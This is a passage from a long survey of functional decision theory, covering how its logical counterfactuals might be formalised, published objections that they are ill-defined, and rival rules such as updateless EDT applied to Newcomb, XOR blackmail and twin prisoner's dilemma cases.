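*Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply the missing operation, a logical version of Pearl's do-operator. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a predictor drives a traveller out of the desert only if it expects her to pay on arrival. Here the rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1.

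An FDT agent should compare getting 999 if her algorithm outputs "pay" with getting 0 if it outputs "refuse". But she is already in town when she decides. If she holds her location fixed, refusing leaves her with 1,000, so she refuses.

CDT never faces this difficulty, because the effects of an action lie in the future and the agent can't have observed them yet. A logical graph can have an arrow from "my algorithm pays" to "I am in town", which she can see. The do-operator therefore needs a rule for observations that lie downstream of the choice, meaning that they depend on it. It also needs a rule for the links leading into the choice from its own causes. This gives four versions:

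| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links from the choice's causes | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave those links in place | Refuses to pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

To pay without having committed herself earlier, the hitchhiker has to forget that she is in town. The post's final formulation also cuts the links, but its author is unsure whether it should. The two versions in which she pays give different answers in a logical variant of the termite letter problem. Early in life, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether you die soon. If you keep the links, you burn the money because doing so is good news about your survival, whereas if you cut them, you keep the $10. The author doubts that anyone could find such a proof unless the two events were connected.

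Forgetting what lies downstream of the decision also erases information, but the graph now determines what to erase. The hitchhiker forgets that she is in town but keeps the rule that connects her rescue to her payment. Getting the right counterfactuals therefore depends on drawing the graph correctly.

The post starts with an intuitive sketch of the causal graph and tests it against the agent's probabilities. A causal graph implies that certain facts are independent once you know certain others, so if the probabilities don't fit, you revise the graph. The test doesn't work when the agent already knows the facts, because their probabilities are then 0 or 1 and learning more can't change them.

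The post suggests two ways around this. One is to rewind the agent's beliefs to a time before it knew, for example to an earlier step of a logical inductor. The other is to compare proofs. Let L(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A. Then A and B depend on each other if

L(A and B) < L(A) + L(B)

The two proofs overlap. Someone who has worked out what the agent will do has already done much of the work needed to find out what a good predictor has forecast. This test applies even to facts the agent already knows. The author would extend it from proofs to less rigorous arguments, because agents can be confident of many things they haven't proved.

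One commenter objects that this captures only positive dependence. In probability theory, one fact can make another less likely, but having a proof of A can never make B harder to prove. The formula is also symmetric in A and B, so it can't by itself show which is upstream. This matters because the direction of the arrow determines what the hitchhiker forgets. The author concedes that several graphs can fit the same pattern of independence and still imply different effects for interventions, but expects real graphs to contain enough other variables to settle the direction.

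Another difficulty is that an agent can count her copies twice. Suppose one possible world contains many more copies of her than another. She counts them once if she treats her own existence as evidence for the crowded world, and again if she credits her choice with what all her copies do. To prevent this, the author lets her update on logical arguments but never on observations. She then has to distinguish between doing a sum in her head and reading the answer off a calculator, a boundary the author considers arbitrary. This rule also seems to make the forgetting step unnecessary for the hitchhiker, who would never have updated on being in town. The step would still matter for conclusions she had reached by reasoning.

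The author illustrates why logical links are worth the effort with an example in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times. Each copy can press a button at a cost of $1, and the agent wins $1,000 if at least two copies press. If all three press, she gains $997. A CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press expects only to lose $1 by pressing.

A commenter replies that CDT does better if the copies can randomise. With a smaller prize of $5, the best policy is for each copy to press with a probability of about 88.7%, which earns $2.16 on average, compared with $2 if all three always press. If the other two copies follow this policy, the third neither gains nor loses on average by pressing, so CDT permits it to follow the policy too. But CDT also permits all three never to press, which the commenter considers the more robust solution.

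Another commenter questions the method of argument. The author wants a decision theory to express our true reasons for a choice but compares theories by whether their verdicts seem right, and a theory could pass that test for the wrong reasons.

### What different graphs hold fixed

MacDermott and colleagues also treat FDT as an intervention, but they put the agent's whole decision rule into the graph. Each variable has a "mechanism", a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes, and the mechanism for the agent's choice is her decision rule. In their version of CDT, the agent sets her choice and holds fixed everything she has observed, whereas in their version of FDT she sets the rule and ignores all her observations, including those that don't depend on her choice. Setting the rule leaves fixed only what the rule doesn't influence.

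If the agent sees the prediction before choosing, and the prediction depends on her choice, the arrows form a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. This framework avoids the loop by making predictions depend on her rule instead.

The graph still doesn't determine how far a change in the rule extends. Suppose twins run the same source code on separate machines. Setting one twin's rule could mean changing how the code compiles only on her machine, which leaves the other twin unchanged, or changing how it compiles everywhere, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues use the first meaning for CDT and the second for FDT. Both meanings produce well-formed graphs, so choosing between them requires something besides the graph.

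Sjölander replaces the graph with a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation may include an error term, which stands for all the influences the model leaves out, and an agent is a particular set of error terms. To ask what would happen if she acted differently, one deletes the equation for her act, puts in the new act, and keeps all her error terms the same. In Newcomb's problem, her winnings are

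U = xA + z(1 − Y)

Here x is the amount in the small box and z the amount that may be in the large one. A is 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes only the large one, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. A doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so changing her act leaves the prediction fixed, and taking both boxes always adds x to her payoff.

One can also change the agent's decision theory, as Sjölander does to compare CDT with EDT, and the prediction may then change too. The agent's error terms stay fixed, so she is the same person with the same background but reasons differently.

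This second comparison avoids impossible suppositions, because a person could follow a different theory. One could also, in principle, teach people different theories and measure how the predictions change, whereas MacDermott and colleagues know of no such experiment for logical dependence. But someone standing in front of the boxes can't use a comparison made for a policy-maker to work out which change to imagine. Sjölander also assumes that people act independently of one another. This excludes the twins case, where FDT most needs a logical notion of dependence.

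### Searching for both answers at once

Many of the proof-searching agents share a weakness because they search for proofs in a fixed order. If PA were inconsistent, the first search would succeed whatever statement it was trying to prove, and the agent would take the corresponding action. PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, which is why it proves that action 1 yields no utility in the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture.

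transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, identifies this fault in FairBot and similar programs, which cooperate if PA is inconsistent. The post, dated 3 December, proposes a program that goes through all the proofs in PA one by one. It cooperates if it first finds a proof that it should cooperate, and defects if it first finds a proof that it should defect. If it finds neither, it runs forever. An inconsistent PA would prove both statements, and the order of the proofs would decide between them, so the design doesn't favour either action in advance.

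The behaviour of such a program depends on what "should" means. In a new version of FairBot, "I should cooperate" means that PA proves the opponent cooperates. "I should defect" means that a proof that the opponent defects comes before any proof that the program itself defects. The author found these conditions by brute-force search and has no rationale for them. The new FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. The author's software ran out of time on the match between two copies of the new FairBot, but Anthropic's AI model Claude found a lemma that, together with Löb's theorem, shows that they cooperate.

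The new design may run forever and never choose. Its behaviour also depends explicitly on which proof comes first, and in the five-and-ten problem that order could decide whether an agent takes the $5 or the $10. The post covers only the prisoner's dilemma, and applying the method to the five-and-ten problem would still require a suitable meaning for "I should take the $10".

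## Whether the impossible alternatives are well defined

An FDT agent has to know what would follow if her function gave an output that it does not give. Proof searches and graphs are ways of calculating an answer, but they don't show that the question has one. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable. In a paper for the Amsterdam Colloquium, he argues that most people can use FDT without ever having to suppose anything impossible, and that several existing theories might cover the agents who do have to. He accepts CDT, but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

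### Two readings of "my algorithm"

There are eight planets, and the number of planets might have been nine, but eight could not have been nine. This is because "the number of planets" can refer to different numbers in different possible worlds, while "eight" always refers to the same one.

"My decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the algorithm the agent actually has, δ, or whichever algorithm she has in the world under discussion, δ̂. Philosophers call the first reading "de re" and the second "de dicto". If δ returns "one box", then "δ returns two boxes" is false in every possible world, but "δ̂ returns two boxes" is true in any world where she has a two-boxing algorithm.

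Death in Damascus, one of Kocurek's test cases, shows how the de dicto reading works. You are in Damascus when Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He works from a book, written in advance, that lists the time and place of everyone's death. You will have a peaceful evening if you stay but be up all night if you flee to Aleppo. CDT gives no stable advice, because the more likely you are to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. FDT recommends staying, since Death will probably be waiting wherever your algorithm sends you.

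Suppose you are a settled person who will in fact stay. To evaluate fleeing, you can imagine having been a restless person instead. Whoever wrote the book would then have foreseen a restless person's choice and written "Aleppo". You are comparing dying rested with dying exhausted, and both are possible.

According to Kocurek, the de dicto reading also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, as FDT's defenders want. Wolfgang Schwarz had suggested something similar in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asking why the agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is an ordinary claim that might have been true.

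Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the idea of imagining a different function, because the prediction would still be about the old one. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes their argument when it presents impossible worlds as a big challenge for FDT as it stands. The argument fails in Death in Damascus, because Death's appointment book depends on what you are like, so it would have been different if you had been different.

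The objection is stronger when the other player is your twin. Suppose you both run the same program on separate machines. If an engineer copied both programs from one master version, then perhaps your twin's program would have been different if yours had been. But if aliens wrote your twin's program independently, it would have stayed the same, just as replacing one of the two distant calculators would not affect the other. FDT recommends cooperating with either twin, but the de dicto reading seems to support cooperating only with the first. Kocurek doesn't test this reading on the twin prisoner's dilemma. It gives FDT a coherent supposition in the cases he considers, but loses some of the dependence without causation that distinguishes FDT from CDT.

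### Agents who know their own code

The two readings come to the same thing for an agent who satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Write P(s ‖ A) for the probability of s on the supposition that A is true. The condition is:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends a) = 1

She is certain that she would still have her present algorithm even if it recommended something else. If she supposes that δ̂ recommends fleeing, she must also suppose that δ does, and vice versa, because she takes them to be the same algorithm. Every outcome therefore has the same probability under both suppositions, and she is again supposing something impossible.

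Few people satisfy this condition, because few know how they make decisions. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who learns her algorithm through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a theorist so convinced of one decision theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, and FDT was designed with such agents in mind.

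But even these agents don't have to satisfy it. A woman who knows that her vase is intact can still suppose that she dropped it and it broke. Likewise, an agent can be certain that she runs δ and still think that she would have been running something else if her algorithm had recommended fleeing. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume both that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and that she holds this fixed whatever she supposes. He guesses that they have a reason for this but notes that they don't give one. One possible reason is that an agent who stops holding it fixed loses her reason to cooperate with the alien twin.

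The de dicto reading is close to erasing your knowledge of your own code. Chris Leong's agent removes that knowledge from her list and then compares complete worlds containing different agents. Kocurek's agent keeps it and sets it aside only while she is supposing. Both then have to decide which other algorithm to imagine. Someone who differs from you only in fleeing Damascus this once might have fooled the writer of the book, while someone restless enough to be predictable might never have settled in Damascus.

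### Whether the probabilities still add up

If the agent does have to suppose something impossible, she needs to know what follows from it. Mathematicians suppose something impossible when they prove that there is no largest prime by assuming that there is one. Schwarz observes that in such proofs they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, everything would follow from supposing that the agent takes an option she doesn't in fact take, even that the large box contains a round square.

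This is close to the orthodox view in philosophy. Williamson introduces that view in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with the sentences "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is". On the orthodox view, both are true if whales could not have been fish, even though they seem incompatible. An agent who accepts this can't rank her options. That is why *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full specification of FDT needs a "non-trivial" theory of logical counterfactuals, as well as a theory of when two algorithms are similar.

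Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities would break the standard axioms. Let T be "my function returns two boxes", and let N be some elementary facts of arithmetic that together imply T is false. Let P* be her probabilities once she has supposed T.

1. P*(T) = 1, because she is supposing T.
2. P*(N) = 1, because she is still certain of elementary arithmetic.
3. N implies not-T, so P*(not-T) is at least as high as P*(N), and is therefore also 1.
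4. P*(T) + P*(not-T) = 2, but the axioms require these two probabilities to add up to 1.

She could avoid this by giving up her certainty about arithmetic, but Schwarz says that "all bets are off" if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1.

The expected-utility formula needs coherent probabilities. Suppose the contradiction spreads until "the large box is full" and "the large box is empty" both have probability 1. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than anyone can win. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences, can be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent when the agent supposes something.

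Kocurek replies that the objection uses "not" in two senses. When a theorist describes what someone believes, the theorist's logical words can differ in meaning from the believer's. For example, intuitionist logicians don't accept "A or not A" for every statement A. A classical theorist can say that such a logician gives "A or not A" a probability below 1 in the logician's sense of the words, and exactly 1 in the theorist's sense.

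Write ¬ for the agent's "not" and − for the theorist's. When she supposes a contradiction, we can have

P*(A and ¬A) = 1

P*(A and −A) = 0

with "and" also taken in the agent's sense in the first line and the theorist's in the second. The axioms apply only to the theorist's words, so P* can satisfy them even though the agent is supposing a contradiction in her own words.

This answers the charge that such probabilities must be incoherent, but coherence alone doesn't determine which probabilities she should use. If she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", P* can satisfy the axioms whether it makes the large box 1% or 99% likely to be full, and FDT's recommendation depends on which probability P* assigns.

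Schwarz raises another difficulty that the reply does not address. The supposition concerns what FDT recommends in general, not an event at a particular time and place. It is unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem can hold its answers to all the others fixed. Suppose she can't, and that to imagine FDT recommending that she pay a blackmailer, she must also imagine it recommending that everyone drive on the wrong side of the road. She might then refuse to pay in order to avoid car crashes.

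### Where the consequences could come from

Kocurek surveys three families of theories that could supply the missing probabilities. The best known adds impossible worlds to the usual theory of counterfactuals, on which "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds. An impossible world can break the laws of logic. For example, "A and B" might be true there although A is false. A contradiction therefore doesn't have to imply everything, and the agent can consider a world where her function returns "two boxes" and the large box is empty.

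To evaluate impossible alternatives, an agent needs to know which impossible worlds are most like ours. A natural condition, from a 1997 paper by Daniel Nolan, is that any possible world is more like ours than any impossible one. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness violates this condition. There are possible worlds where an agent's algorithm recommends two boxes because she has a different algorithm. But when an agent who satisfies Robustness supposes that her algorithm recommends two boxes, she ignores all of these worlds and considers an impossible one where her present algorithm recommends two boxes.

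Grounding theories instead add mathematical facts to causal graphs, with arrows from each fact to the facts that hold because of it. For instance, 17 is prime because no number other than 1 and 17 divides it. If we suppose that 2 divides 17, then 17 is not prime, but 2 + 2 is still 4. FDT already assumes a graph like this. Grounding theories help explain what its arrows mean, but Kocurek agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that we have no method for discovering these arrows comparable to the methods for discovering causes.

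The approach Kocurek develops furthest, partly in work with Ethan Jerzak, replaces impossible worlds with changes in what words mean. Someone who says "if whales were fish" can imagine using "fish" in a sense that includes whales and ask what would then be true, without having to imagine an impossible animal. To evaluate a counterpossible, one takes pairs of an interpretation and a possible world, keeps those that make the "if" part true, and checks whether the rest is true in them. Kocurek and Jerzak proved that, for a simple formal language, this gives the same logic as impossible worlds.

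However, many different reinterpretations can make the same sentence true. An agent who supposes "my function returns two boxes" could take "my function" to refer to a function that does return "two boxes", which brings her close to the de dicto reading. She could also swap the meanings of "one box" and "two boxes", which would make the sentence true in a world where she takes only the large box and finds the million. The swap is silly, but the method itself doesn't exclude it.

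Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which interpretations are reasonable, and writes that "in a sense, the problem of counterpossible lingers". He doubts that any single ranking of worlds or any single graph suits every case, and suggests developing one for each application. Artificial agents might learn which rankings or graphs earn the most utility in typical situations, but the result would depend on how their trainers measured success. A system scored only on cases where the blackmailer's letter had already arrived would learn to pay, while one scored on everyone who might receive a letter could learn to refuse. FDT's defenders and critics disagree about which of these measures to use.

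### The case that there is no answer

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), which Jessica Taylor posted on LessWrong in October, reaches a much more negative conclusion. The title alludes to the fable in which the mice agree that a bell on the cat would save them, but no mouse can put it there.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to find out what depends on a function's output, but in one place they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". jessicata argues that it is philosophical as well. Her more cautious claim is that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, which she thinks they already concede. Her own view is that it is ill-posed, and the argument runs as follows:

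1. Take a mathematical theory, such as PA or standard set theory, that can describe computer programs. It should be consistent. If a program halts on some input, the theory should prove that it does, and if the program returns a certain output, the theory should prove that too.
2. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes something false about a program: that it halts when it really runs forever, that it runs forever when it really halts, or that it returns one output when it really returns another. Suppositions that imply one of these also count.
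3. FDT's formula tells the agent to set the output of the FDT procedure to each option in turn. For every option except the one the procedure really selects, this is a computational logical counterfactual.
4. There are no computational logical counterfactuals. FDT is therefore ill-defined, and nobody can adequately formalise it.

The dispute is about step 4, and an example shows why someone might accept it. If an agent's program runs for a thousand steps and returns "one box", PA can prove that it does. PA can also prove that no program returns two different outputs on the same input. Adding "this program returns two boxes" to PA therefore produces a contradiction.

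Removing the contradiction requires changing something in the calculation. Suppose that at step 612 the program checks whether 990,000 is greater than 11,000. If we imagine that it is not greater, the same comparison comes out differently in every bank and every physics experiment, and the imagined world has little to do with Newcomb's problem. If we imagine instead that only this run of the program goes wrong at step 612, which is possible because hardware fails, the predictor's copy would still return "one box". FDT requires a change that affects every run of this program and nothing else. It is hard to find a mathematical fact that we could change with only this effect, because the program uses the same arithmetic as everything else.

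Some false suppositions about programs are consistent with PA. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in PA and halts only if it finds one. It never halts, but by Gödel's theorem PA can't prove this, so adding "this program halts" to PA creates no contradiction. But an agent that makes a decision runs a program that halts, so this exception doesn't help FDT.

The contradiction doesn't prove step 4 on its own. The theories Kocurek surveys are designed to allow only limited conclusions from contradictory suppositions, so step 4 also needs an argument that none of them gives the right conclusions, or that there are no right conclusions. On whether there are any, Kocurek says the answer depends on context, and jessicata says the question is ill-posed. Both positions imply that the published formula doesn't determine what the agent should do until somebody adds to it, but Kocurek and jessicata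 disagree about whether a suitable addition exists.

The argument also applies only to the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published. jessicata says it does not cover UDT or "logical EDT", in which an agent treats its program's output as evidence instead of intervening on it. The argument does not affect the optimality theorems for modal UDT, because that theory uses ordinary "if … then" statements and never has to alter a mathematical fact. jessicata adds that Wei Dai briefly criticised logical counterfactuals in 2019.

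Some of FDT's supporters already accept much of this. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that FDT may have problems with its definitions, but holds that well-defined variants can achieve what FDT attempted. It sketches one meant to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz identified. If such a variant works, FDT's recommendations could be kept even if its original formula can't. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the weaker defence that the classic problems don't require the full theory. That is true in practice, since it is clear which arrow to draw in Newcomb's problem. But if jessicata is right, the arrow records what FDT's defenders want the agent to assume, and no mathematical fact makes it correct.

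### Suppositions the agent can't yet refute

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent can compare her options with short derivations that use no contradiction, as long as she doesn't use what she knows about her own output. From "my program cooperates" and "my twin runs the same program", she can derive "we both get 7", and from "my program defects" she can likewise derive "we both get 4". A defender of FDT might therefore say that none of this machinery is necessary. But if her program in fact cooperates, combining that fact with "my program defects" would let her derive any conclusion.

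An informal proposal called the epistemic criterion makes this a rule. A logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what she knows. She counts as knowing a mathematical fact only if she already has it in mind or could work it out with almost no effort.

For example, most people don't know whether 3,871 is prime. Someone who supposes that it is can still infer that 11,613, three times as large, is not. That inference is correct whether or not 3,871 is prime, and she can't derive a contradiction from her supposition as long as she doesn't know it is false. Once she finds that 3,871 is 7 × 7 × 79, the supposition is no longer valid, so she drops it and everything she inferred from it.

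Applied to decisions, the criterion lets an agent consider any output she hasn't yet ruled out. While she is deliberating, "I take one box" and "I take both" are both valid. Once she decides, one of them stops being valid, but she no longer needs it. This seems a fair description of ordinary deliberation. It also fits the robot in Taylor's earlier critique, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). The robot takes an action and only later simulates its own source code to confirm that the code leads to that action.

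The criterion has a problem if the robot can work out its output before comparing its options. If its program is so simple that predicting the result takes almost no computation, then by the criterion's definition the robot already knows what it will do, so only one option is valid and it has nothing to compare. This may be harmless when the choice is between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, if the program is a good one. It is worse for the diner who sees the pudding that a perfect predictor has cooked for her. She can easily infer that she will eat it, so refusing is not a valid option, even though it would have been the best policy.

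If the program is complicated, the robot may never finish predicting itself. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates both problems with a parable. A robot called SophistBot launches pizzas from a space station and guarantees the shortest route. When one pizza takes an hour to arrive, the customer sues, presenting a simulation in which another route takes 15 minutes. SophistBot answers that this route would have taken six hours, and that the simulation is unrealistic because it covers only the pizza's flight. SophistBot argues that a complete simulation would include its own programming, which made it choose the hour-long route, so no accurate simulation could show it choosing another.

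The customer wins, because every delivery robot plans with the simpler simulation. Another robot explains that they have all tried the complete one. In each case, a simulated copy of the robot started its own simulation, which contained another copy that did the same, until the computer ran out of memory.

The simpler simulation works by leaving out the robot's program, much as Leong's agent erases what she knows about herself. That is fine for pizza, whose flight depends only on how the robot launches it. But in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the large box depend on the program, so a simulation without the program would leave out the connection that FDT relies on. The customer ends by wondering whether one could simulate the whole station and still use the result to make plans.

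Even when the agent doesn't know her output, the criterion tells her only which outputs she may suppose. It doesn't determine what follows from them, and if she works that out by ordinary inference, she can get answers that FDT rejects. The homeowner who receives the termite letter hasn't decided whether to pay, so she may suppose either option, but ordinary inference leads her to pay, as an EDT agent would. To get FDT's answer, she would have to know that her decision doesn't affect whether she has termites, and for that she needs the same graph as before.

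The criterion also makes the validity of an option depend on how much the agent has calculated, so a faster computer could make an option invalid even if the problem stayed the same. A commenter under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* recalls that in 2023 Martín Soto seemed interested in examining an impossible world that would remain stable under any amount of computing power. A world in which 3,871 is prime isn't stable in this sense, because dividing by 7 shows that 3,871 isn't prime.

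## Decision rules that do without logical counterfactuals

An agent still has to compare her options when she can't say what would follow if her function returned something else. In 2020 Jessica Taylor, who later argued that logical counterfactuals are ill-posed, proposed two ways to do without them. Both concern a robot that reads its source code, A, takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that A returns X. The robot believes it could have taken another action, Y, but A can't return Y.

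### A robot that learns its own code

Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can look for ordinary statements such as "if I take X, I get at least $10" and take the action with the best guaranteed result. Modal UDT works in much the same way. Once the robot has taken X, every statement that begins "if I take Y" is trivially true, but by then the robot no longer needs them.

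The robot erases no information, because it has not yet worked out its own choice. But nobody who has worked out that choice can judge whether it was good. For example, a faster computer that has already simulated the robot can prove anything about Y. The robot also needs protection against spurious proofs, as in the five-and-ten problem. Because it updates on what it sees, it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, even though before the coin toss it would have committed to paying. The known optimality theorems for this kind of reasoning do not cover all fair problems, because they exclude predictors that search for proofs.

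Taylor came to prefer the second alternative, letting the code vary. The same program can't implement two different policies, so if the robot's policy had been to take Y on reading "A", its program would have been different, say B. It would then have read "B", and its action would have depended on how its policy responds to "B". Nothing impossible happens in this world. The puzzle arose from assuming that what the robot reads before it acts can't depend on how it would act, which is false when it reads its own code.

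This closely resembles erasure. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who considers taking both boxes has to disregard having seen the million, because a two-boxer would not have seen it. The robot disregards having seen "A" for the same reason, but only within the alternative it is imagining. That alternative also has a different past, because somebody must have written B instead of A. Taylor expects the difference to come from different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics. The result is much like one of Leong's raw counterfactuals, and it leaves open the same question of which other program to imagine.

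A commenter shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the robot has often chosen between left, which always pays $10, and right, which pays $5. To consider going right, it imagines a world where its program goes right despite all this experience. Such a program may come from a very unusual world, where going right might pay $100. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are much richer than ours, the robot may keep going right about a tenth of the time, imitating a program that did well by luck. Taylor replies that imagining a perfect maximiser choosing the worse option is even stranger, but accepts that the approach has a lot in common with EDT and its trouble with the smoking lesion. Taylor has not developed the idea into a full decision procedure, so nobody can yet say whether it works on all the fair problems.

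### Conditioning on what a program returns

The same commenter would rather use conditional beliefs. An agent can assign probabilities to what her program will return, as she can for any unfinished calculation. She then asks how likely the large box is to be full given that her program returns "one box". Conditional beliefs like this differ from counterfactuals. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is surely true, while "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful. The agent needs only statements of the first kind, so she never has to imagine that arithmetic is different.

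The facts EDT needs are also easier to learn. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an EDT agent needs only correlations, which she can estimate by recording the choices and payoffs of similar agents facing the same problem. Nobody has a comparable method for discovering the logical dependence that FDT requires.

But the agent must not know too much about herself. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) divides an agent into a system that forms beliefs and a system that makes decisions. The belief system can't condition on an option it has ruled out, so it must be uncertain about the algorithm and inputs that the decision system uses. A conditioning agent must therefore never have had the knowledge that Leong's agent erases. The best choice in Newcomb's problem then depends strongly on how much more she thinks the predictor knows about her decision system than she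 does.

### Twins who are not quite identical

Conditioning and intervening can lead to different choices when two agents reason in similar but not identical ways. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that real agents could only approximate FDT, and that each would do so in its own way, for example by estimating expected utilities from random samples. Two such agents run different algorithms, which both depend on the ideal theory but not on each other. So when one agent intervenes on her own algorithm's output, the other agent's output stays the same.

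Take Topper's payoffs again: 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 1 when only one player defects. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. If she intervenes, p is the same for both options:

Value of cooperating = 7p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 6p

Value of defecting = 10p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 + 6p

Defecting is always worth 3 more, so both agents defect and get 4 each. If she conditions instead, what matters is the probability s that the other agent does the same as she does:

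Value of cooperating = 7s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 6s

Value of defecting = 4s + 10 × (1 − s) = 10 − 6s

Cooperating is now better if s is above 75%. Suppose each agent independently follows the ideal theory's recommendation with probability a, and she thinks this recommendation is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". They then act alike with probability a² + (1 − a)², which exceeds 75% when a is above about 85%.

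| Chance that each follows the ideal theory | Chance that they act alike | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 5.08 | 5.92 |
| 90% | 82% | 5.92 | 5.08 |

However, the post's argument assumes that she doesn't know what the ideal theory recommends, and she might work that out just by thinking a little longer. Once she knows that it recommends cooperating, her own choice is no longer evidence about the other agent's, and she should expect the other agent to cooperate 90% of the time whatever she does. Defecting is then worth 9.4 and cooperating 6.4, so conditioning also leads her to defect.

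The post considers several replies on behalf of FDT. One is that the two agents might happen to run exactly the same algorithm. With these payoffs, an agent who intervenes should cooperate if she thinks the chance of this is above 50%. According to the post, the chance is probably far lower, because the slightest difference between the algorithms breaks the link.

Another reply is that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly on simple problems like this one. The post treats an algorithm's recommendations for all problems as a single logical fact, so it objects that the agents would then have to agree precisely on which problems are simple. This seems too strict, because FDT's formula sets the output only for the problem at hand, and two calculators of different makes can agree on one sum even if they disagree on others.

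A third reply is that each agent could see herself as an imperfect copy of the ideal theory and intervene on the theory's output, which affects both agents. They would then cooperate, though the post leaves open whether they would really influence each other or only pretend to. FDT still lacks a general account of such partial dependence.

Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Agents with little computing power may overlook the correlation between them, and agents whose developers started from different principles may not be similar enough.

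### XOR blackmail

The standard objection to conditioning is the termite letter, usually called XOR blackmail because exactly one of the letter's two statements is true ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or"). *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* puts the chance of termites at 1%. The homeowner's policy determines when the letter comes:

| Her policy | If there are termites (1%) | If there are none (99%) | Average cost |
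|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

An EDT agent pays when the letter comes, and this policy costs her an average of $990 more than refusing.

An updateless EDT agent avoids the mistake by conditioning on her policy and ignoring that the letter has come. She compares the average costs and refuses. She still erases information, namely what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless EDT disagrees with FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, and call it "probably an adequate substitute for FDT".

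One such problem is the smoking lesion, and a small change to the termite case produces a similar one. Suppose that people who would refuse to pay tend to live in slightly older houses, so that 1.1% of them have termites, compared with 1% of those who would pay. The average cost is then $11,000 for refusers and $10,990 for payers. An updateless EDT agent who knows only these figures pays, although paying doesn't make her house newer. Knowing the age of her house might remove the correlation, but only if she is allowed to use that knowledge. Updateless EDT therefore needs a rule for which background facts to keep, much as Leong's method does.

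Ignoring observations also doesn't help with conclusions the agent has reached by reasoning. In the Troll Bridge puzzle, an agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, loses 10 if the bridge collapses and gets nothing if it stays put. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent relies on PA, which is consistent, so the bridge is safe. But suppose PA proved that crossing leads to a collapse. The agent would then cross only if PA also supported the opposite conclusion, which would make PA inconsistent, and the troll would destroy the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing leads to a collapse, crossing does lead to a collapse. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to a collapse, and the agent stays put.

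An agent that conditions on crossing is vulnerable to this argument because it is certain of whatever PA proves. The commenter who favours conditional beliefs suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining P(B | A) as P(A and B) / P(A). The agent could then deny that crossing would lead to a collapse. But something other than the usual formula would have to determine conditional probabilities, and it is hard to say what, just as FDT's defenders have found it hard to say where their graph comes from.

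Updateless EDT gives an answer whenever the agent has probabilities for her policies and their outcomes, so it applies to unfair problems as well as fair ones. MacDermott and colleagues do not prove that its answers are optimal for either kind.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a much more developed theory of this kind. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so each agent has beliefs about which "universe" it is in, where a universe includes the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. To evaluate an action, the agent updates these beliefs as if it had observed itself taking the action, and then predicts its reward. If it thinks another agent may resemble it, its own choice is evidence about what the other will do. The paper leaves FDT aside because FDT is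 hard to formalise in this setting.

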